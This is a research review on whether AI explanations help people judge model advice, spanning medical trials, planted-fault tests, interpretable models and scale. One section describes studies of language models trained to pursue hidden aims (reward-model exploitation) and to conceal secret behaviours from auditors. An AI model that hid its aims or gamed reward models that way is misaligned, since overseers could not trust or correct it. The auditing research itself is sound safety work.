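Generative AI has not much changed the results of people working with AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative models. People with AI did better than people alone, by a g of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone, by a g of 0.35. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI.

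Vaccaro and colleagues also report that people gained more from AI in studies where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They treat this as a hypothesis. It looks more favourable than Haag's result, but it comes from comparing different studies, and those that included explanations may have used better models or easier tasks. Haag's comparison is the better guide to what an explanation adds, although it covers few systems that resemble current language models.

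### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

In most experiments people never learn whether the advice was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten had conditions in which people saw the correct answer after each case. The studies typically had a single session and no practice, with a median of 30 cases.

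Berger and colleagues compared how well a person and an AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse (g = −0.31). When people had both, the pair did better (g = 0.30), though the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Feedback may help people use explanations because they need to see some outcomes before they can tell which explanations accompany bad advice.

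This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The favourable group contains only 24 results, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. The measure also can't show whether the explanations caused the improvement. In Bansal and colleagues' study, workers given feedback and explanations beat the model, but so did workers given feedback and only a confidence score. A proper test would compare people given neither feedback nor explanations, feedback only, explanations only, and both. It would measure accuracy on the later cases, after people have had a chance to learn.

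### Skin diagnosis by laypeople and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran one of the largest recent experiments on explanations and expertise. In one part, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, of which the model classified ten correctly. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. One group saw only these, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The table compares accuracy with and without the model's help, in percentage points.

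| Advice | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result but lowered performance the most when the model was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. By the formula above, it improves the overall result as long as the model is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people would react the same way to a less accurate model. The overall gain is therefore better evidence of this model's quality than of whether people understood it. Laypeople also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated poor.

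Someone who followed the model on every photograph would still have scored 83%, higher than the 76% participants averaged with its help. Participants would have done even better by spotting the model's two errors, but the explanations made that harder.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on predictions but did not meaningfully change accuracy. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions.

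The 153 primary care doctors in Xu and colleagues' other experiment had a harder job, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the model raised this by 21.5 percentage points. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article about the published trial, reports that doctors recognised the model's mistakes and did best with the prediction alone, while written explanations helped them least. The lead researcher suggests this is because doctors check advice against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas laypeople use it to form one.

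Good reliance means accepting correct advice as well as resisting errors. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right in about 79% of them, but with its help the doctors' first choice was right only about a third of the time, and their three choices included the correct diagnosis about 60% of the time. They must have passed over a good deal of correct advice. The two groups also did different tasks, so we can't attribute the difference between them to expertise alone.

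When the model was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. An interface that asks people for their own answer first might therefore prevent more errors than a better explanation would.

### When the explanation shows that the model is wrong

Regulators have suggested that explanations could protect doctors from a faulty model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical trade publication, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For six patients they also saw a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians saw image-based explanations too. For three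 of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately given a systematic bias.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The biased model lowered it by 11 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered about two of those points. The interval for that recovery ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may not have helped at all. The biased model's explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, and Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this easily and ignore the predictions.

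The trial took place online, with a young group of clinicians and written cases, so doctors at a bedside might be more careful or more hurried. The result still undermines the assumption that accurately showing users a model's fault is enough to protect them. They must also know what a sound explanation would look like and be willing to overrule the model when they see a bad one.

### Averages that hide individuals

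Trials with specialists are usually small. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, then to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, and practice could have contributed to the improvement because everyone did the stages in the same order. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

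The clinicians reacted very differently from one another. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. The clinicians who later called the explanations helpful were mostly those who had improved. Ratings therefore seemed more reliable here than in most of the earlier experiments, but this result comes from ten people.

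When a model's advice is a numerical estimate, there is no simple way to separate following it from rejecting it. Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on the model when the person's own estimate was better, and under-reliance as failing to rely on the model when its estimate was better. By this definition, reliance was appropriate in 66% of cases without explanations and 69% with them.

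In another small trial, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts this trial among the more reliable in its field. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The extra 0.8 points from the heatmap were not statistically significant. A gain of that size might be worth having in surgery, but the trial was too small to establish it.

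### Trials in which explanations helped

Some experiments with experts have found that explanations improve performance. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) compared AI advice with and without heatmaps. The heatmaps raised performance by 7.7 points among factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and by 4.7 points among radiologists looking for lung lesions. A review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes a trial in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

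It probably matters that explanations in the inspection tasks, unlike those in the other tasks, make the answer quick to check. A heatmap over a circuit board shows the worker where to look, and the worker can then see whether there is a scratch, so the explanation doesn't have to be convincing. Highlighted words in a beer review don't make the answer quick to check, because the reader still has to weigh the whole text. Jabbour's clinicians also had heatmaps and expertise, but lung disease is harder to confirm by looking at one spot. This account fits the results but hasn't been tested. An experimenter could test it by varying how easily people can verify the highlighted evidence.

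Other positive results come from the study's design. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct. Any explanation that makes people agree with the advice more often will improve accuracy in such a test. In the invented loan example, counting only the 80 files that the model got right would show accuracy rising from 87.5% to 92.5%, even though overall accuracy did not change.

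Even a sound positive result applies only to the interface that was tested. Bansal and colleagues placed the model's advice to one side of the logic questions to discourage people from copying it, and Xu and colleagues found that it mattered whether people saw the advice before or after making their own judgement. A lender should test the interface its officers will use, with a realistic share of wrong recommendations and enough of them in total. Xu and colleagues' laypeople each saw only two wrong predictions, which is enough to compare large groups but too few to assess one person's judgement.

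### Finding a planted fault

Developers use explanations for a different job, which is to discover that a model relies on something it shouldn't. An X-ray classifier might have learned to recognise the tag of a hospital that treats the sickest patients. Researchers can test whether explanations reveal such a fault by planting one:

1. Train one model on clean data and another on data in which the tag gives away the diagnosis.
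2. Add the tag to new images and confirm that only the second model changes its output.
3. Give each tester one of the models at random, with or without explanations. Let everyone see its outputs.
4. Ask whether the model is fit for use and, if not, what is wrong with it.
5. Compare how often testers reject the faulty model and the clean one.

The test needs a clean model to show whether explanations help people detect faults or just make them more suspicious. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testers with explanations reject 70% of faulty models and 60% of clean ones, while testers without explanations reject 40% and 20%. Here the explanations mainly make people suspicious, because testers reject more models of both kinds and the gap between faulty and clean models is only 10 points with explanations, compared with 20 without.

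Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They planted several kinds of defect in image classifiers, including a background that gave away the class, wrong labels in the training data and randomised weights. Computed comparisons showed that some attribution methods could reveal reliance on the background but not the wrong labels. They then asked 54 people to judge whether models that classified dog breeds were good enough to recommend. Participants mostly failed to identify the defective models from the attributions and relied instead on whether the predicted breeds looked right. Checking predictions is reasonable, but it misses the faults that matter most here, because a model that relies on a hidden shortcut predicts well as long as the shortcut is present in the data.

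A 2022 follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, focused on shortcuts that the user doesn't know to look for. It tested attributions, concept-based explanations and methods that list the most influential training examples. None was reliable when the shortcut was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight background blur. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use it, which is why step 5 needs a clean model.

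Knowing what to look for makes a large difference. SHAP did help people detect the planted fault in the SimEvals experiment, but they were asked about that specific fault. Explanations are therefore better suited to checking a suspicion than to finding a problem nobody suspects. A team that suspects a model relies on hospital tags can also test this directly by adding and removing the tags, and any explanation should have to outperform that simple method.

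Planted faults are usually easier to find than natural ones. An experimenter who wants a measurable effect makes the tag predict the diagnosis almost perfectly, so the model relies heavily on it. A natural shortcut may be weak, spread over several features and partly legitimate. A method's success on planted faults therefore overstates how well it would reveal natural ones. If the method fails to reveal even an obvious planted fault, that is strong evidence against it.

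### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

A language model could pursue an aim that its developers did not intend and still behave well whenever they test it. To find out whether auditors could discover such an aim, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have one, as they describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. The researchers used invented documents to teach the language model that reward models have certain biases, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that this later training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

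Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found the aim, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed to find it.

The fourth team lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals, so the comparison cannot show whether interpretability tools produced this result. Searching the data was unusually effective here because the data contained documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. An aim that arose naturally might leave no such documents. Only one team had restricted access, so skill and luck could also explain the difference. The exercise does show that auditors with full access can find a hidden aim of this kind, which nobody had demonstrated before under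 blind conditions.

To measure what each tool contributes, a researcher would randomly assign teams to four conditions: prompts only, prompts and internals, prompts and data, or all three. If teams succeeded half the time without internals and three quarters of the time with them, the study would need roughly 55 to 60 teams per condition to detect the difference reliably. Companies are unlikely to hire that many experts for several days each, so researchers have replaced the human auditors with AI agents.

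*AuditBench*, a benchmark from 2026, does this with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. The researchers give an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate the models and compare its success rate with each set. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed no access to the models' internals, especially ones that used another model to generate many varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not improve the agent's conclusions.

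That gap resembles the one between explanation scores and human understanding. A tool may present the right clue to an investigator who overlooks it or can't tell it from false leads. Human experts might use the same clues better, so the benchmark shows which tools help this agent most, but not how much they would help people. Planted behaviours were also easier to find when models had learned them from invented documents than from demonstrations. An audit method that works on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another, and may be even more likely to fail on an aim that arose by accident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise says it is unclear whether current methods for studying a network's internals can deal with the failures that tests of behaviour miss.

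## How the size and form of a simple model affect the people who read it

A developer who doubts that explanations will reveal a model's faults can use a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree or a linear model. As Lipton argued, though, these are not always easy to follow. Several experiments have measured which kinds of complexity make simple models hard to use.

### Ways to measure complexity

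Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a rule list that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
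4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This model has three inputs (age, sex and prior offences), three rules that predict arrest, and five conditions, which researchers often call terms. Age and prior offences each appear twice. The list defines no new concepts, but it would if it called people who meet rule 2 "young repeat offenders" and used that phrase elsewhere. The number of steps depends on the case. Making a prediction for a 19-year-old man takes two comparisons, and no prediction takes more than four.

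Reducing one kind of complexity can increase another, since a new concept may shorten several rules but gives the reader one more thing to learn. The common claim that people can handle about seven items at once, which Rudin repeats, doesn't tell a developer how many rules to allow, because an item can be large. A reader who recognizes the three agencies in "CIAFBINSA" can treat it as three items instead of nine letters.

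### Rules, concepts and repetition

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured how much each kind of complexity slows people down. They used decision sets, which are sets of independent if-then rules. One example rule in the accompanying technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), recommends "dairy or vegetables" when the conditions are "rainy and grumpy or calm". The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens, or the medicines that suited them, so nobody could answer from general knowledge.

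Participants had the rules in front of them while they predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. One pair of experiments used sets of 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. A second pair used 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, and a third pair repeated the relevant conditions between 2 and 5 times. The table shows the estimated extra time for each addition.

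| Addition | Medicines, extra seconds | Recipes, extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One term in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds. The effect of concepts was statistically significant in both settings. The effect of repetition was not significant. The paper's text reports significant effects of rules and output terms only for recipes, but its p-values, after correction for multiple tests, are significant only for medicines.

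Lage and colleagues found that readers took longer when a concept was defined once and then referred to by name than when it was written out in full each time. The difference was 13 seconds for medicines and 8 seconds for recipes. The researchers had expected the opposite, but readers may have lost time looking up the definition. The concepts were unfamiliar and appeared only a few times, so a term that loan officers already use every day might save them time. The researchers also wrote only one rule set for each combination of conditions, so quirks of particular sets could have affected the estimates.

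None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had asked people to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. The researchers also kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, mostly because the others failed the practice questions, so a typical newcomer might well make more errors with longer rules.

The kind of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on size, people had lower odds of answering correctly when asked about a changed fact than when asked to predict the recommendation. The odds were about a quarter as high with medicines and less than a fifth as high with recipes. Someone with a 90% chance of predicting the recommendation correctly would have had a 69% chance of answering the question about a changed fact correctly with medicines, and a 62% chance with recipes.

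Developers of decision sets have often tried to reduce the overlap between rules, which limits repetition. These results suggest they should worry more about length, and especially about introducing new concepts.

### Counting the steps in a calculation

The number of rules can't be used to compare a tree with a linear model, but the number of steps can, at least in principle. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations a program performs to compute one output. At each branch of a decision tree, the program fetches a value, checks whether it has reached an end point, and makes a comparison. The end point itself takes two operations. For an input that passes d branches,

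operations = 3d + 2.

In one of their trees, an input that passed five branches took 17 operations, and another that passed ten took 32. Checking the same tree's decisions about two applicants can therefore take very different amounts of work.

For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, participants filled in a worksheet. One version had five inputs with weights 0.2, −0.09, −0.26, 0 and −0.21, and a constant of 0.02. If the inputs are 100, 50, 20, 10 and 30, the calculation is:

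1. Multiply each input by its weight, giving 20, −4.5, −5.2, 0 and −6.3 (five operations).
2. Add these together to get 4.0 (four operations).
3. Add the constant to get 4.02 (one operation).
4. Compute 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−4.02)), which is about 0.98 (four operations).
5. Compare the result with 0.5 and answer "yes" (one operation).

That makes 15 steps by hand, slightly fewer than the 17 for the short path through the tree. But comparing two numbers counts the same as multiplying by −0.26, though most people find comparing easier. The count also leaves out shortcuts. For example, a reader who knows that the probability is above 0.5 whenever the total is above 0 can skip step 4. A small neural network from the same experiment, with two inputs and two layers of three units, takes 47 steps, counted the same way.

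Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people online to work through one model of each type. Each person computed the output for one input, then predicted the output after a small change to that input, with their earlier work still visible. Someone guessing would be right half the time on each question and a quarter of the time on both. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had done their best.

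| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did no better than chance on changed inputs to the neural network. Their performance on the original inputs did not differ significantly between the network and logistic regression, perhaps because both were presented as similar worksheets.

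People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy also clearly fell for trees, but showed no clear trend for regression or networks. The operation counts for regression and networks barely overlapped, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type. The count is therefore a reasonable way to compare two trees, but a poor way to compare a tree with a regression.

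With regression, more than a third of participants got the wrong answer on a task with only two possible answers, even though they had step-by-step instructions. This is sobering because many people regard regression as the standard example of a readable model. Lage and colleagues found no comparable effect of complexity on accuracy, and their stricter screening may be one reason.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

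Being able to calculate a model's output doesn't necessarily help someone use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in total. Their two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Their eight-input model kept these weights and added six more. Both gave the same rounded prices for the ten ordinary apartments in the test.

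People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model. But in the first experiment, people who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups that had a model, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back at the data, but it appeared again in the second experiment, in which they divided all the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States. Showing people a formula seems to help them predict a model only if the formula is short.

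People who saw the two-input formula did not follow the model significantly more closely than people who saw eight inputs and no weights. The model's prices for ordinary apartments were more accurate than people's own estimates, so people would have done better by copying them.

The formula also has an obvious weakness because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1,516,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly.

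In the third experiment, people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model. The disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared, which suggested two possible causes:

- **Information overload.** The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the apartment's strange layout.
- **Anchoring.** In the first two experiments, people had to predict the model's price before giving their own. Those who saw the formula could work out the model's high price, which may then have pulled their own estimates up. Those who didn't see it often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower number.

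The fourth experiment did not ask people to predict the model's price, so they had no prediction of their own to serve as an anchor. It used only the two-input model, with its weights either visible or hidden. Half of the 800 participants also saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who did not. Both groups corrected the model more when they saw the message, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

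This fits the overload account, but the message both pointed out the layout and told people to act on it. It could therefore have helped people who had noticed the extra bathrooms but assumed that such a precise formula accounted for them correctly. "Overload" also seems a strong word for two weights and a constant. A message that only described the layout, followed by a question about what people had noticed, would separate these explanations better.

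Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. The fourth experiment directly supports the warnings. Asking for an estimate first fits the third experiment and a similar result in the skin-diagnosis trial.

The researchers used the formula to work out which apartments the model would misprice. An auditor with a day to spare could do the same, but someone pricing one apartment after another may be too busy with the numbers to ask whether they make sense.

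### Questions that are hard even for a computer

A computer can answer readers' questions about a model for them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, therefore compared types of model by how much computation the answers require. For a given question, they counted one type as more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first type falls in an easier class of computational problems.

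One of their questions, which a refused applicant might well ask, is what is the smallest change that would alter a decision. If every input is either yes or no, this means finding the fewest answers that would have to be different.

Suppose a lender uses this small tree:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment this year? If no, go to question 3. If yes, go to question 2.
2. Does she have a steady job? If no, refuse. If yes, go to question 3.
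3. Is her debt high? If yes, refuse. If no, approve.

An applicant has missed a payment, has no steady job and has high debt, so the lender refuses her. To find the smallest change, work backwards from the ends of the tree. Approval has a cost of 0 and refusal has an infinite cost, because no further change can help once the tree has reached it. At each question,

cost = the smaller of (cost if her answer stays the same) and (1 + cost if her answer changes).

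At question 3, keeping her answer leads to refusal and changing it leads to approval, so she needs one change from there. At question 2, keeping "no" leads to refusal, while changing it to "yes" leads to question 3, where she needs another change, for a total of two. At question 1, keeping "yes" leads to question 2 and so to two changes, and changing it to "no" also takes two in total. She therefore needs two changes: lower debt, and either a steady job or no missed payment.

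The computer visits each question once, so it can easily handle a tree with a million questions. Linear models are easy too, because the computer can rank the inputs by how far changing each one would move the total, then change them in that order. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and most theorists believe none exists. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since with 100 inputs there are about 17 trillion ways to change exactly ten of them.

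The rankings differ for other questions. Here "easy" means that a method exists whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means theorists believe no such method exists.

| Question about a decision | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these inputs alone settle the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
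| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Neither trees nor linear models are better on every question. Linear models still have an advantage over networks on the last question, because a computer can efficiently approximate the answer for a linear model. Barceló and colleagues also proved, under a further standard assumption and for networks with limited numerical precision, that the smallest change is harder to find in some deeper networks than in shallower ones, such as those with 36 layers compared with 6.

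These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easy to analyse. They also concern how hard an answer is to compute, not how hard it is to understand. "You need two changes" is equally easy to read whether it comes from a tree or a network, and a tree with a million questions counts as easy to analyse even though no one could read it. The theory is most useful as a warning about post-hoc explanations. A lender can guarantee that it has found the smallest change for a tree, but for a large network it may have to settle for the smallest change its software found.

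Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability. Others have since extended the approach. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) applies it to whole models as well as single decisions, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) to combinations of models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) to models that add up separate contributions from their inputs.

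### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many developers choose a complex model because they expect a readable one to make more mistakes. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable. She argues that when data comes in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. She says the rule list at the start of this section is equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of its forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a list that needs three entries.

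Rudin also argues that being able to read a model can make it more accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included cable records from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data, a benefit that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset leaves out.

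These examples show that the trade-off isn't universal, but they don't show how often it occurs. Rudin reports that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she had worked mostly with tables of data from health, justice, energy and finance. She accepts that deep learning greatly improved computer vision, but argues that developers can make vision models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. The next section discusses the trade-off for language models.

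In the law review article *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations but think that choosing a readable model can mean accepting less accurate predictions, for example in medicine. They would rather people face that trade-off openly than rely on explanations added to a black box.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both sides of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They trained models to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. On both problems, the best black box was right 89% of the time and the best readable model 88%.

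However, a developer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed a difference between the models in the housing case. Among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, which might be all that tax inspectors could visit, 85% of the best black box's selections were correct, compared with 78% for the best readable model. For students, both models scored 77% on this measure.

Bell and colleagues then tested understanding with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one readable model, either a tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP values. For each model, they predicted its output for one student or house and named the input that mattered most to it overall. There was no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task, and people found the readable models more confusing.

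People who saw the tree did especially badly on the second task. Only 20 of the 76 shown the housing tree correctly named the house's official grade as the most important input, compared with 71 of 84 shown the linear regression and 75 of 88 shown the black box with SHAP. Many chose an input at the top of the tree or at one of its ends. The mistake is understandable because a computed importance score combines the effects of every branch, so readers can't see it directly in the diagram.

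This experiment is weaker evidence against readable models than it first appears. Everyone, including people with a black box, received a list of the most important inputs, which nearly revealed the answer to the second task. Some people were also confused because the question was about the model as a whole but came with a particular student or house. On the first task, a teacher can guess, without using the model's internals, that it will class a student with poor grades as likely to fail. Slack and colleagues used invented data, which ruled out such guesses, and trees did clearly better.

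Each person also answered only one question of each kind per model, so the experiment could have missed modest differences. The black box that people saw was a random forest, which combines many trees, but a different black box was the most accurate. In the housing test, the random forest scored 78% on the quarter of houses ranked highest, the same as the single tree. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to the most accurate black box.

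Still, the results are a reason not to treat a model's type as proof that people understand it. A lender choosing between a tree and a black box should compare their errors on the decisions it has to make, then test both with its own loan officers. Even if the officers misread the tree, an auditor can check every rule in it directly, which is an advantage over the black box.

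## Whether larger neural networks are harder to read from the inside

Eight weights were too many for some readers in the apartment experiments, and the largest neural networks have billions. In June 2026, Horvitz and West warned in *Science* that people may understand AI systems less as the systems grow. Many researchers who study the internal workings of networks make a similar assumption. Venkatesh (2026) writes in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this assumption influences which networks they study, but that they have rarely tested it under controlled conditions.

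Reading a network from the inside means working out what its units, internal features or circuits do, which is only one kind of understanding.

### Why size could hurt or help

Larger neural networks may be harder to read from the inside because they have many more pairs of units that could interact. A layer of 1,000 units has about 500,000 such pairs, and a layer of 10,000 has about 50 million. Larger networks may also spread a task over more components and have more backups, which would make circuits harder to isolate.

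The opposite argument depends on superposition, which means storing more features than there are units by letting features share them. Suppose a layer has two units and the network needs to record three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own pair of activations:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To check for A, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in A's pair and adds the results. The total is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is present. If the network treats negative totals as zero, it gets the right answer whenever one feature appears alone. When A and B appear together, the total for A drops to 0.5, so the reading is less clear. The arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

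The first unit is hard for a person to interpret because it changes when any of the three features appears. With three units, the network could give each feature its own. A larger network might therefore be easier to read, because it has less need to make features share units.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give this as one reason to expect size to make models easier to interpret. They add that vision models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because these models rely on features that people would recognise.

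But a larger network can also learn more features. If the number of features grows as fast as the number of units, the crowding stays the same. Neither argument shows which grows faster, so researchers have to measure what happens.

### Guessing which image activates a unit

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image classifiers. The smallest was GoogLeNet, a network then almost ten years old, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most had learned from about a million labelled photographs, but two had learned from 400 million images. The test worked as follows:

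1. Pick a layer at random, then a unit in that layer, until there are 84 units from each network.
2. Show a person nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly.
3. Show two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and ask which of them fits the strongly activating set.

Thirty people judged each unit. Altogether, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

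When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. No network was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice, so it could have missed smaller ones. The networks' own accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relation to how well people read their units.

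In another version, the examples were synthetic images that a program generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. These images helped less than photographs did for all seven networks tested, and people tended to do worse with the more accurate networks.

The 80% figure overstates how readable the units are. The strongly activating photographs, including the one people had to identify, came from the 200 that activated the unit most, out of more than a million. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme pictures. Even a slightly less extreme strong picture, taken from the 99th percentile, where over 10,000 images still activated the unit more, caused a steep drop in accuracy with photographs and brought it close to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to read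 in the first test were not necessarily easy to read with less extreme pictures.

The invented "legal text" feature in an earlier section had the same problem. But a unit might do one thing at its highest activations and something else at lower ones, which would make the harder test unfair. The researchers checked 15 GoogLeNet units and found that each unit's activations formed a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster at the top. This is only partly reassuring, because several kinds of image can still produce a smooth spread of activations.

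The experiment shows that newer and larger vision networks did not become easier to read when no one was trying to make them so. But it covered a narrow range of sizes, and the largest network had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it can't show what happens in a network a thousand times larger. The networks also differed in ways other than size.

### A flaw in the test

A person can sometimes pick the right photograph by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If all the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other must be the answer.

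Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by rerunning the test on two of the nine networks. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which contained almost no information about what the unit responds to. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, when they should have been only guessing.

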